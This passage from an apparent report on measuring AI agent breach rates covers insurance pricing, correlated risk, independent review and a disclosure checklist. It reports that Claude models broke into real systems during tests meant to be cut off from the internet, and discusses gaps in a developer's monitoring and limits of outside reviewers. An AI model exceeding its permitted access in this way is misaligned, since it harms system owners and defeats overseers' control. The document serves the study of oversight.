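*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) prices individual tool calls as the agent works. The contract fixes a safe alternative for each kind of action, such as drafting a large refund for human approval. The software charges each risky action against a limited reserve and substitutes the safe alternative when the reserve is too small. In tests with three language models and a real database, a small reserve prevented all losses. But a small reserve blocks most risky actions, so this result does not show that the prices were right. Refunds below a fixed cap are also not charged against the reserve, so it would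 not limit an agent that wrongly paid thousands of small refunds.

Deductibles cause a similar mismatch. With a deductible of $1,000 per claim, the retailer's insurer would never pay for a $150 refund. The premium would depend on rare, expensive errors, which a well-measured breach rate for ordinary refunds does little to predict. Suppose one such error costs $500,000 and the log of 20,000 episodes contains none. By the rule of three, its rate could still be 0.015%. At that rate, the next 20,000 episodes would produce about three such errors and a loss of $1.5 million.

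Insurers also have to worry about many customers failing at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose a faulty model update has a 5% chance each year of raising every customer's loss from $30,000 to $300,000. However many customers the insurer has, the average loss per customer will have a standard deviation of at least

$$\$270{,}000\times\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}\approx\$59{,}000.$$

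Trout and colleagues suggest excluding failures of the underlying model from ordinary policies for now, which would leave operators to bear that risk themselves.

### Should the operator or an outsider do the testing?

The retailer can test its agent more easily than anyone else. It can compare the complete log with its payment records, and its staff know which exceptions to the policy are genuine. It may not be free to share the private details in customers' messages. But the retailer also wants a low failure rate, and its staff may have seen the outcomes before committing to a prediction.

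An outsider has less reason to prefer a low rate and can withhold the labels from the calibrator until the prediction is final. An outsider can also apply one definition to several operators, whose own figures would seldom be comparable. METR, an evaluation organisation, examined the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but it did not measure breach rates on logs.

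The retailer and an outside reviewer can share the work. The reviewer could label the test episodes on the retailer's computers and hold back the labels, as in the blind protocol. Customer data would stay within the company, and the reviewer would publish only counts. Staff could explain the policy without learning the verdicts. There appears to be no published example of this arrangement for agent logs.

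The outsider could instead check the retailer's labels, which takes less work, but a small check provides little information about rare breaches. If the outsider rereads 300 episodes that the retailer labelled clean and finds no breach, up to 1% of the clean labels could still be wrong, which is twice a claimed breach rate of 0.5%. It is more efficient to secretly add known breaches to the sample that the retailer's reviewers label. If the reviewers catch all 20 added breaches, their sensitivity is at least 86% with 95% confidence, provided that real breaches are no harder to spot.

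### Independent review in practice

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance asking banks to have these models validated by people independent of those who build and use them, and to compare predictions with actual outcomes. The validators could be bank employees. A large operator of AI agents could set up a similar team to check its failure rates, though the team would still answer to the same management as the people who estimate them.

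METR's reviews of the AI company Anthropic go further, because the reviewers are outsiders. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, though they thought its evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment. Examples that were only in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, which readers of the public version could not have discovered. However, reviewers who see only a company's own report cannot find problems the company has overlooked.

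Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such an oversight. Its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access, and reported three incidents. While collecting transcripts for METR, it found more with internet access that the first search had left out, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a meaninglessly low rate, because only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look.

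In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) nevertheless lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR was free to disclose the removal and to publish its main conclusions, so readers know that they have to take part of the argument on trust.

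METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In a later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

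Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies. The objection about authority is strong, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. But the fourth incident shows that a reviewer without legal power can still improve a count if the operator has to assemble its logs for someone else.

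### What to ask for beside a published rate

Suppose the retailer publishes a breach rate of 0.6%. An insurer or customer should ask for seven more pieces of information:

| Item | What the retailer might report | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A refund paid against the policy in force that day | A narrow definition leaves out some wrongful refunds |
| Exposure | 2,000 random episodes from June, each counted at most once | Episodes in which no refund was possible dilute the rate |
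| Detector error | Human reviewers, who caught all 20 planted breaches | Missed breaches make the rate too low |
| Interval | 0.31% to 1.05%, at 95% confidence | A small sample looks like firm evidence |
| Split | June held out; calibration on January to May | The test may have reused the calibration data |
| Number of attempts | One configuration, tested once | The rate may be the lowest of many |
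| Date | June 2026, with the versions of the model, tools and policy | The agent or its work may have changed since |

A reader with access to the log can check most of these entries. But the log may not show tests that the retailer ran elsewhere and discarded, so the number of attempts is best checked against a registered plan.
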